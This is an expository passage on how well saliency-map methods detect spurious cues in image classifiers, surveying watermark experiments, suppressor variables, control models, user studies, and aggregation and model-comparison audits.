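Since lightness has no location, the study compared the attribution to the lightness channel with the average across the three channels. Four of the five methods attributed more to the lightness channel in brighter photographs and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. But a network that has learned "dark means animal" should use darkness as much as brightness. Only deconvolution behaved as hoped, attributing slightly more to the channel for both darkened and brightened photographs when lightness was informative, and showing no noticeable difference otherwise.

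### How far the result reaches

Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps depend mostly on the test image and little on the model, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They used one fairly small type of convolutional network and each method's default settings, and did not test Grad-CAM or occlusion. Their watermark was also only a moderately good cue, since it indicated the correct class 80% of the time and the animals were also visible. In the textbook experiment described earlier, where a white square predicted the class perfectly, both Grad-CAM and the plain gradient separated the two networks almost completely.

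They also took absolute values, which may have hidden a real difference. The networks that had never seen a watermark did worse when half of the images had one, and worse still when most of the dogs did. This suggests that the watermark pushed them towards "cat", whereas it pushed the first group towards "dog". A map that kept the signs could show that contrast. The watermark did influence these networks' output, so their high scores, up to 3.18, are not simply mistakes.

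Better evidence for the maps comes from LRP's developers. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used pictures of 3 to 10 geometric objects and a network that answers questions about them. Which object matters depends on the question, so the same picture can have different correct maps. An edge detector would fail this test, but LRP put most of its relevance on the right object.

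*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put a shape and a digit in each image, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label. Even guided backpropagation did this, so its failure in the 2018 sanity checks may partly reflect the choice of task.

In both experiments, a network could safely ignore the other objects. The watermark on the cats and dogs often lay across the animal, and a network may have to detect a watermark to discount it.

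### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is unrelated to the label by itself, but it helps a model remove noise from a variable that is related. Suppose a disease brightens a patch of lung by 10 grey levels, and some scans are 10 levels brighter all over.

| Scan | Lung patch | Background | Patch minus background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, darker scan | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Healthy, brighter scan | 110 | 110 | 0 |
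| Diseased, darker scan | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Diseased, brighter scan | 120 | 110 | 10 |

If the four kinds of scan are equally common, the background alone gives 50% accuracy, because it has the same values in healthy and diseased patients. The patch alone gives 75%, because a patch value of 110 occurs in both groups. Subtracting the background from the patch gives 100%, so a good model has to use the background. The gradient of this difference is $+1$ for the patch and $-1$ for the background, and a saliency map that ignores sign marks both equally.

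The suppressor can even look more important than the real sign. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the best linear weights for two features with correlated noise. If $c$ is the correlation, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the noise levels in the informative feature and the suppressor, then

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\, s_1}{s_2}.$$

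When the correlation is 0.9 and the informative feature has three times as much noise as the suppressor, the suppressor gets 2.7 times as much weight as the informative feature. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all gave the suppressor some importance. The methods that gave it none used statistics from the training data as well as the model.

Whether such a map is wrong depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), from the same research group, treats attribution to a suppressor as an error because the feature is statistically independent of the label. By the definition of "faithful" used here, the map is correct because the model does use the background. But a developer looking for spurious cues would still wrongly flag the background, and forcing the model to ignore it would cut accuracy from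 100% to 75%. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) similarly argues that a high score for a protected attribute such as race may mean that the model is removing the attribute's influence.

A simple check is to compare the marked area across the classes in the training data. If its brightness and texture have the same distribution in every class, it may be a suppressor. This check misses cues that predict the label only in combination with other cues.

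*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) builds a similar check into the map. Its method, PatternLocal, starts from a local linear approximation such as LIME's, then scores each feature by how strongly it varies with the approximation's output across similar training images. In the lung example, the background gets a score of zero. PatternLocal reduced false attributions on synthetic images, but in this kind of search it risks highlighting features the model doesn't use. A watermark that usually accompanies horses will vary with the output "horse" even if the model uses only the animal.

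### How prominent objects crowd out subtle cues

When a developer is looking for a subtle cue, high attribution on a logo that the model doesn't use wastes time and can also hide the cue. Suppose a 224-by-224-pixel image contains such a logo, covering 12% of the picture, and a 12-by-12-pixel mark that the model relies on. If both get twice the average attribution per pixel, the logo receives 24% of the total and the mark 0.6%. The logo also has about 42 times as many pixels, so if the values in both regions vary at random around the same average, the map's peak is about 42 times as likely to fall on the logo.

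A faint mark will probably get less heat than the more visible features around it. An edge filter's response is proportional to contrast, so an edge of 5 grey levels produces a twentieth of the response of an edge of 100 grey levels. To the extent that a saliency map behaves like an edge filter, it will rank the mark below the higher-contrast outlines of objects in the picture.

Crowding also affects how much we should trust earlier successes. Clark and colleagues note that brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a map can mark them correctly simply because they stand out. They call for tests in which the informative feature blends into its background. The faint squares in the rehearsal plan above would work for this.

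### Three controls

The control that takes the least computation is an edge map of the same image at the size the model receives. A Laplace filter makes one by multiplying each pixel by 4 and subtracting its four neighbours. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) compared 16 attribution methods with such filters on small images where the answer depended on a shape made of blocks. When the shapes moved and rotated over smooth, cloudy noise, the Laplace filter located them better than nearly all the methods. The researchers concede that the shapes stood out strongly in those images.

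Heat that matches the edge map may still show what the model uses, because a model can rely on something with sharp edges. But edges can't explain heat where the edge map is nearly blank, so a developer looking for faint cues should examine those places first. The developer should also check whether similar heat recurs in other images, because a noisy map will have some by accident.

The next control is to recompute the map after giving the network random weights, which takes minutes and requires no training. Following Sundararajan and Taly, the developer should keep the signs of the attributions and leave out pixels that equal the baseline. All the layers should be randomised, because otherwise the lower ones keep their trained weights. If a patch stays just as hot, its heat is not evidence of anything the model learned. If the heat disappears, the map depends on the weights in some way,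 but a map of pure noise could also pass this test.

The most informative control is a matched reference model, which has the same design and a similar task but is known not to rely on the cue. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into 100,000 photographs of scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the first network to guessing and left the second as accurate as before. Their model contrast score is

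$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}}),$$

where $G$ is the average attribution per pixel on the object. The image is the same in both terms, so heat that comes only from the object's prominence cancels out.

Such a comparison would help in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which added a watermark to photographs of faces and made its transparency depend on whether the person was smiling. LRP maps highlighted the watermark, and the study presents this as clear evidence that the model uses it. The model may well do so, but Clark and colleagues got similar highlighting from networks for which the watermark was uninformative.

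The reference model should be trained on images that contain the cue equally often in every class. In the cat photographs, Integrated Gradients gave the watermark a score of 1.89 in networks that relied on it. Subtracting the 1.72 from networks trained with an uninformative watermark leaves 0.17. Subtracting the 2.44 from networks trained without any watermark leaves −0.55, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't rely on the watermark. With differences this small, a developer needs several networks of each kind to rule out chance. The developer also needs to have a particular cue in mind, because balancing a cue across the classes requires knowing what it is.

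## Looking for a cue nobody has named

Often a developer has no particular cue in mind. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a finished network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag, but she doesn't know this. She can look through some saliency maps for anything that seems wrong.

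### Images without the cue

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that test images often contain the same spurious cues as the training images, so the engineer can't tell from test accuracy whether the network relies on them.

Her chance of seeing the cue depends on how common it is. If a share $q$ of the images contains it and she opens maps of $n$ random images, the chance that none of them contains the cue is $(1-q)^n$. Suppose there are ten classes of equal size, and the cue occurs in 5% of the images of one class, which is 0.5% of all images. With 20 maps, she has a 90% chance of never seeing it. She would need about 600 maps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* adds that such cues often change position between images, so she can't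 count on finding a hot spot in the same place on each map.

The images a model gets wrong, where many developers would start looking, may not contain the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* trained a network to tell sheep from cows, using training images with a planted red patch that indicated the class. The network then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, and Grad-CAM could not mark a patch that was not in the picture. The study found the patch by tracing the mistake back to the training image that had influenced it most.

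A map can sometimes mark where a cue is missing, as Grad-CAM did in the textbook experiment with the white square. But the person scoring those maps knew which corner to check, and anyone else would have seen a highlighted patch of ordinary background. *Introduction to Computer Vision* concludes that maps can expose a shortcut only if the developer knows to check.

### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

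Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: estimating an age group from an X-ray of the hand, grading arthritis in the knee, and naming one of ten dog breeds. For each faulty model, they planted one cue in one class of the training images. The cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

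The training images kept their real labels, so a model could have ignored the cue. To check, the researchers defined a spurious score. Let $j$ be the class that had the cue in training, $f(x)$ the class that the model predicts for image $x$, and $x + c$ the same image with the cue added. The score is

$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big[f(x+c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big],$$

where $x$ is an image without the cue. If the model assigns 100 untagged X-rays to other age groups, and 90 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when someone pastes in the tag, the score is 0.90. The researchers counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

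A high score proves that the cue can override the rest of the image, but the model still needs the bones to tell the other age groups apart.

Three measures then compare the maps:

- The known-cue measure compares a faulty model's maps of images containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
- The unknown-cue measure compares a faulty model's maps with a normal model's maps on images without the cue. A high score is bad, because the faulty model's maps then look normal.
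- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps on images that contain the cue. A high score is bad here too, because the normal model then appears to rely on the cue.

All three use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local patterns of two pictures and is 1 if they are identical. The table gives the scores for the hand X-rays.

| Method | Tag, known cue | Tag, unknown cue | Tag, false alarm | Blur, known cue | Blur, unknown cue | Blur, false alarm |
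|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, and the researchers report similar results for the stripes. The maps failed on blur, even though the measure assumes the developer knows about the blur. No method scored above 0.35 on any of the three tasks. This fits what Zhou and colleagues found for their less visible planted cues.

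Some of the failure on blur may come from the ideal map, which marks the whole background. Much of the background in a hand X-ray is nearly black, so blurring changes little there. A model could rely on just the smeared strip next to the hand, and a faithful map of that model would score badly.

The false alarms are a serious problem for anyone who does notice a highlighted tag. The researchers also compared the normal models' maps with the ideal map that marks only the tag. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.76 on normal models and 0.71 on faulty ones, so the tag stood out slightly more in the maps of models that didn't rely on it. For the hand X-rays, the faulty models scored higher, at 0.65 to 0.56. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment had a similar problem.

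The developer also has to choose which class to compute a map for. Adebayo and colleagues advise using the class that the cue predicts, since a map for "late puberty" may not show a tag that the model treats as evidence for "pre-puberty". A developer who doesn't know the cue doesn't know which class it predicts either, and would have to compute and inspect a map for every class.

### How much the maps changed

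The researchers conclude that the methods could not definitively reveal reliance on an unknown cue. That may be too harsh by their own scale, which treats an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and more than 0.75 as high. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 on the unknown-cue measure, so the faulty models' maps looked quite different from the normal models' maps, even on X-rays without a tag. The exception was guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly change even when the network's weights are random.

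This difference may be of little use to the engineer, who has only one model and no normal version to compare it with. It also may not come from the tag, because networks trained from different random starting points can produce different maps, and none of the measures compares two normal models with each other. If two normal models also scored 0.37, that score would not be a sign of a problem.

On many of these images, a faithful map shouldn't change much, because both models have to assess an untagged adult hand mainly by its bones. The clearest warning should come from untagged X-rays of young children, where the cue the faulty model learned to rely on is missing.

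The scale is also less reliable than it looks. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) tested the measures on artificial maps. Maps of pure noise scored 0.996 on the unknown-cue measure and 0.965 on the known-cue measure, where noise should score low. By contrast, Adebayo and colleagues report an SSIM below 0.00023 for two random images.

The likely reason for this contradiction is a small constant $C$ that SSIM uses to avoid dividing by zero. For two unrelated noise maps with the same average, the index is roughly

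$$\frac{C}{2\sigma^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the map's values. On a scale from 0 to 1, $C$ is usually 0.0009. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 then gives an SSIM of 0.005, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 gives 0.99. The score thus depends heavily on how the program scales the maps, and "weak similarity" in one study may not mean the same in another.

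Cardozo and colleagues also trained a classifier that could often tell faulty models from normal ones by their saliency maps, even on images without the cue. They say people often can't see the differences it used.

### Two hundred people judge the models

Similarity scores don't show what a person would do with the maps, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study. They asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (would definitely not recommend it) to 5 (definitely would). They warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious cues.

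Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. Others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and participants in the control condition saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
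|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only TCAV led participants to conclusively reject the faulty models, and only when they had been given a warning. TCAV can't help with an unnamed cue, though, because someone has to define the concept first.

Still, the maps had some effect. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, one point below the normal model and one point below the control group's rating of it. The researchers mark this result as statistically significant. With the influential training images, the faulty model's median rating also fell to 3, but so did the normal model's, so the images seem to have made people wary of both models.

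In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, Müller (2024) views these data more favourably than Adebayo and colleagues do, counting them as a benefit because people became less willing to recommend a biased model. Müller also finds that the evidence for saliency maps is most consistent in tasks that involve detecting bugs or biases.

Both readings fit the numbers. A rating of 3 could be enough to make a careful developer investigate, but it doesn't show that anyone had identified the cue, since a participant may have rated the model lower because its maps looked messy. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

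Participants may not have relied much on the explanations. According to a review published by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, people in the 2020 forerunner of this study judged models mainly by their wrong predictions. If a spurious cue also appears in the test images, the predictions stay right, so people who judge this way would have no reason to doubt the model.

### What people notice in a map

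A map also affects which explanations people consider. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in a new photograph. Before each prediction, everyone studied 12 similar examples with the network's results, and half the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples. Those with maps were right 60.7% of the time and the others 55.1%, a small difference that was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.045$).

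Participants also listed the features they thought the network used. With maps, 84% of these were things that can be highlighted on a map, such as ears, legs or a saddle, compared with 55% without maps. The rest were general properties such as background, colour, contrast and lighting, which made up 45% of the answers without maps and 16% with them. A cue spread over the image belongs to this second group.

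Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may divert attention from general properties, but their data don't prove it. The percentages are shares, so the share for general properties would also fall if people with maps simply named more body parts. The study also didn't establish which features the network used, so the participants with maps may have been right to ignore the lighting.

In the same study, when the network missed an animal, the map usually highlighted very little, so participants could not learn from it what the network had failed to find. Across all conditions, they correctly predicted only 37% of these misses. They generally overestimated the network, predicting that it would be right in 67% of cases when it was right in 43%.

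People may look at the right spot and still not know what they are seeing. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 participants and three classifiers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and the classifier's answers, with or without saliency maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps.

The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the third round, participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those without maps. A control group saw maps of visual prominence that did not depend on the classifier. They did no better than participants without maps, so the Grad-CAM maps helped because of what they showed about the classifier.

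The second classifier separated two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, so participants had to attend to details such as veins and leaf edges. Maps helped here too, though less, with third-round scores of up to 86%, compared with 79% without maps. The methods that significantly beat the no-map group on the leaves were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which all score individual pixels. On the huskies and wolves, the methods that did so were Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad. This pattern is consistent with coarse maps suiting large backgrounds and fine maps suiting small details, although the differences between methods on the leaves were small.

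The third classifier often confused two species of fox, and none of the six methods helped people predict its answers. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows where the classifier finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. Highlighting on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the ear's width or its pointed tip. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that maps helped less when the regions looked more alike.

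Three tasks are weak evidence for a correlation, and the fox classifier, unlike the others, may also have had no simple rule to learn. But the explanation is plausible, and it applies as much to a faint cue such as the noisy stripe as to the fox's ear.

### Clinicians and developers at work

Recent studies of clinicians report similar complaints. The radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* used heat maps to locate and check findings on chest X-rays. Some also wanted to know why the system had reached its conclusion, and one suggestion was that it state whether a spot was a calcified nodule or a soft-tissue mass. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, the saliency map got the lowest average satisfaction score of the techniques tested. One surgeon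 objected that it highlighted the most obvious anatomical boundaries more than the neighbouring areas, where surgery is most dangerous.

Maps appear more useful to people who already know what they are looking for. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Some of this gain may come from having already seen the images without the maps. The few lesions that the system missed or barely highlighted were mostly nodules that were under 3 millimetres or had low contrast.

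People may also distrust a map that marks an unexpected place, even when the model is right. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant lesion that its system classified correctly. Seven of the eight readers thought the heat map focused on the wrong region, and only one changed their diagnosis from benign to malignant. This is a single case, chosen because it was controversial, and the map may have marked the wrong region.

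Many people don't study explanations closely enough to notice something small. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) hid an attention test in the explanations that accompanied an AI's suggestions, and 87% of the participants who were shown it failed. The researchers concluded that the test was too well hidden to be a good measure of effort. A subtle cue that nobody planted is at least as hard for a developer to notice.

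People who notice a shortcut may not regard it as a fault. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants judged an AI by concept-based explanations of scenes. They seemed indifferent to overfitting, where a model picks up irrelevant details of its training data, and even rewarded shortcut learning. People may react differently to saliency maps, but the result suggests that developers should agree in advance on which parts of an image the model should not use.

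There is less evidence about developers themselves. AI experts took part in only about 6% of the studies that Müller reviewed. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) surveyed software developers and found that they increasingly need tools for explaining models, but that existing tools fall short.

*How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) is the closest study of developers' work. The researchers gave 18 machine learning practitioners a bird classifier to debug and an interface that combined saliency maps with textual and other explanations. Two-thirds of the practitioners identified bugs, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much the maps contributed. The researchers illustrate the task with a model that recognises a Gila woodpecker by the cactus it sits on, a cue that anyone can see and name.

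Some practitioners identified the wrong bugs because they read the explanations as confirming what they already believed. Müller adds that practitioners could stop searching after finding an apparent problem in a few images. An obvious cue such as the cactus could therefore keep a developer from finding a subtle one in the same model.

Before building the interface, Balayn and colleagues interviewed practitioners, who described forming a hypothesis from a single image and then checking it on more images. Some wanted a program to do the counting, for example by reporting the share of woodpecker images in which the model had used the cactus.

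## Comparing maps across many images and models

A program can do that counting over thousands of maps, which saves time. By combining the maps, it can also reveal a cue too weak to notice in any single one, as long as the cue appears in the same place each time.

### Averaging a faint signal

Suppose a cue adds a little heat $s$ to one cell of a 7 by 7 map, while the heat in every cell varies randomly between images with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the average of $n$ maps, the cue's cell is still $s$ hotter than the rest, but the standard deviation falls to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The table shows the effect of averaging when $s$ is only $0.2\sigma$.

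| Maps averaged | Cue's lead over the other cells, in standard deviations | Chance that its cell is the hottest of the 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3% |
| 25 | 1 | 13% |
| 100 | 2 | 42% |
| 400 | 4 | 94% |

A single map is almost useless here, since any cell has a 2% chance of being the hottest by luck.

The gain shrinks quickly if the cue moves or is missing from most images. If the cue appears equally often in four corners, each corner gets a quarter of the extra heat, and a lead of 4 standard deviations requires 6,400 maps. If it stays in one place but appears in only a fifth of the images, the same lead requires 10,000. A cue spread evenly over the picture, such as dimming, raises all 49 cells equally, so no cell stands out however many maps are used.

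Averaging saliency maps removes only what varies between them. It can therefore also make a logo that the model ignores clearer, because the logo's visual prominence produces high saliency in the same corner of every map.

Plain averaging was enough to reveal the photographer's tag on the horse pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the heat in the Fisher vector classifier's average "horse" map was along the bottom and in the bottom-left corner, while the deep network's average map was hottest near the centre. Only a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, but the heat on it was very strong in those pictures' maps.

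### Sorting maps into groups

When a cue occurs in a minority of images, it helps to find those images first and pool only their maps. Spectral relevance analysis, the procedure that exposed the aeroplane padding, does this in five steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of one class.
2. Add up the relevance within the cells of a 20 by 20 grid, so that all maps have the same size.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it. Let $W$ be the table of links, with 1 for a link and 0 for none, and let $D$ be the diagonal table of how many links each map has.
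4. Compute the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$. The number of zeros equals the number of completely separate groups.
5. Look at some maps from each group.

For six maps in two groups of three, with links only inside the groups, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. There is one zero for each group. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so some of the zeros become small positive values, and the developer looks for the first large jump in the eigenvalues.

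For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the jumps indicated four groups. One group contained maps of horses with riders, and another contained maps of hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two contained maps of the tag, one for portrait photographs and one for landscape photographs. Neither the photographs nor the deep network's maps split this way, so the groups reflected something about the older classifier. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.

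The tag probably produced two groups because fitting tall and wide photographs into the same square puts the tag in different places. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* warns that a watermark that moves around would produce several groups, because the clustering depends on position.

Clustering also works only if the cue is strong in each individual map. Suppose two maps have 400 cells each, and every cell varies randomly and independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared distance between the maps averages $800\sigma^2$, with a standard deviation of about $57\sigma^2$. A cue that adds $3\sigma$ to one cell of one map raises the squared distance by only $9\sigma^2$ on average, so it hardly changes which maps are neighbours. Averaging the maps would easily reveal such a cue if every image had it.

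The April 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* shows the method working on handwritten digits. Half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white, and the zeros' maps fell into two clear groups, one for colour and one for shape. The study recommends clustering maps from deeper layers when cues such as a background texture and a colour cast overlap in the image. People can't read those maps as pictures, so the developer has to look at the images in each group and work out what they share. On harder data, the study found that clustering worked poorly with complex features and very small groups of exceptions, so it may miss a rare, subtle cue.

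### Pooling by name instead of position

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps* introduces Segment Attribution Tables, which avoid the problem of cues changing position between images. A segmentation program outlines and names parts of each image, such as "mane" or "hooves". A second program averages the saliency values in each part, takes the absolute value and ranks the parts. It then averages the results for each name over all images, regardless of where the part appears.

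In the watermark experiment described earlier, the watermark appeared in a random corner of the zebra pictures. Its influence was clear in the tables once about 15% of the zebra training images had it, well before test accuracy fell. Every model was tested on the same images, so visual prominence alone can't explain why the watermark rose in the ranking.

The study also used photographs of six actions, each paired with a setting in the training data, such as climbing with rock walls. It compared a model trained on these photographs with a less biased model also trained on other settings. For climbing, diving and fishing, the less biased model gave more weight to the person and generally less to rock, water and sea. Even so, the person ranked first in only one of the six tables.

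The method's weakness is its reliance on a list of part names. For the pretrained model, the researchers asked ChatGPT to suggest 12 characteristic parts of each class and then edited the lists. The watermark was on the list for zebras only because the researchers had planted it. The segmentation program can also choose the parts itself, but it still has to detect the cue, and it is unlikely to outline a faint stripe or a patch where something is missing. The version of the table used for significance tests also favours parts that are easy to detect, because it ranks undetected parts last.

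### When people cannot see the attribute

OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues published in December 2025, looks for cues linked to a recorded attribute such as the patient's sex. Nobody needs to know how sex shows in the image. The method compares three models:

- the test model, which the developer wants to check
- a balanced model, trained for the same task on data where the attribute does not predict the label
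- an attribute model, trained to predict the attribute itself

A program divides each model's maps into regions, ranks the regions in every image and takes each region's median rank over the test set. If the test model relies on the attribute, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's more than the shared task would explain. With $r$ for the ordinary correlation between two rankings, and $T$, $A$ and $B$ for the test, attribute and balanced models, the partial correlation is

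$$\rho_{TA\cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}.$$

If $r_{TA}=0.8$, $r_{TB}=0.5$ and $r_{AB}=0.4$, the result is 0.76, so most of the resemblance remains after allowing for the balanced model.

Achara and colleagues tested this with Grad-CAM on three tasks. In the face photographs and chest X-rays, the link between attribute and label held in all but 50 of the 10,000 training images.

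| Images | Task and attribute | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Face photographs | Blond hair, gender | 0.85 to 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lung, sex | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| Brain scans | Alzheimer's disease, sex | 0.89 |

As they added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell. For faces it became negative, and for X-rays it mostly dropped towards zero. They think, though they aren't certain, that this is because gender shows in particular parts of the face, while sex affects much of a chest X-ray, for example through the shadow of breast tissue.

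A simpler check, using a linear classifier to predict the patient's sex from each model's internal features, would have missed the change in the X-ray experiment. The classifier's AUROC was 0.924 for the test model and 0.909 for the balanced model. Both models therefore contained the information, but these scores do not show how much either model used it.

The best evidence that OSCAR's regions matter comes from weakening their signal inside the network. For one face model, this raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 21% to 75%, while using shuffled versions of the region map left it at 21% on average. For X-rays, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points with one network and fell by 1 point with the other. The X-ray results are roughly what one would expect if the cue is so spread out that no set of regions contains it.

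The significance test underestimates how often chance would produce a high correlation. It shuffles the regions 10,000 times and checks how often the result is an equally high correlation, which treats the regions as independent. But a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map has only 49 cells, which are enlarged and cut into 196 regions of 16-pixel blocks, so neighbouring blocks have similar values. The correlations above 0.9 would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but a developer should be careful with one of 0.3.

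### Tracing a prediction to the training images

All of these methods pool maps of the images a model is classifying. *Training feature attribution*, from an October 2025 paper, looks for the cue in the training images instead. It first scores how strongly each training image influenced a prediction. If $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_{\text{train}}$ are the gradients of the model's error on the two images with respect to its weights, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

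$$S = \frac{g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_{\text{train}}}{\|g_{\text{test}}\|\,\|g_{\text{train}}\|}.$$

A positive score means that learning from the training image also reduces the error on the test image. The method then differentiates $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels to map the parts responsible for the influence.

To check these maps, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* took 1,000 pairs of training and test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It kept only the highest-scored 20% of pixels in each training image, replaced the rest with the average colour and trained the network for one more step. The error on the test image fell by 0.08, but rose by 0.08 when the 20% of pixels were chosen at random. The advantage over random pixels was statistically significant when up to 60% of the pixels were kept.

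In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of dog pictures in a training set that had a coloured patch, from 0% to 100%, then added the patch to test pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the network mistook more of these ships for dogs, and more of the hottest pixels in the influential training images lay on the patch.

The same tracing revealed the red patch behind the sheep that a network misclassified as a cow. But the developer must start with a suspicious prediction, and the ships were suspicious only because the researchers had added the patch. The maps also share the weaknesses of gradients, and the noise that the study used to smooth many of them could hide a faint mark.

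### An audit of 24 altered models

Some differences appear only when a developer compares a model with others of its kind. Denain and Steinhardt trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting points, and collected 24 networks with something unusual in their training. For each image, they measured how far a suspect's map $z$ was from the reference maps $z_1,\dots,z_{12}$, relative to the distances among the reference maps:

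$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{1}{66}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}.$$

A neural network computes the distance $d$, which approximates how different two pictures look to people. If the suspect model is on average 0.25 from the reference models, and the reference models are on average 0.20 from each other, the score is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. A method detected a suspect model if that model's average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than every reference model's.

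The table shows how many models each method caught. Caricatures are synthetic pictures that exaggerate what a layer responds to.

| Change in training | Models | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark changes, such as heavy noise on every image | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Planted trigger (backdoor) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
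| Class number printed on some or all images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods caught almost every starkly altered model. Three of them missed the same model, which had only very mild adversarial training, a process that teaches a network to withstand small deliberate changes to its input. But most stark changes also lower ordinary test accuracy, so a developer would notice them without maps.

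Denain and Steinhardt then tested whether the score could pick out the images on which a model behaves unusually. They mixed 40 normal images with 40 unusual ones, such as photographs with the trigger. For the backdoored models, all four attribution methods separated them almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 94% to 100%. Integrated Gradients, which had caught only one of the six backdoored models, scored 94% to 99%.

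These results are consistent, because the 50 photographs in the first test did not contain the trigger, and a faithful map of a backdoored model should look normal on such images. Comparing models can work very well when the images contain the cue, so a developer does best to use images from the place where the model will be used.

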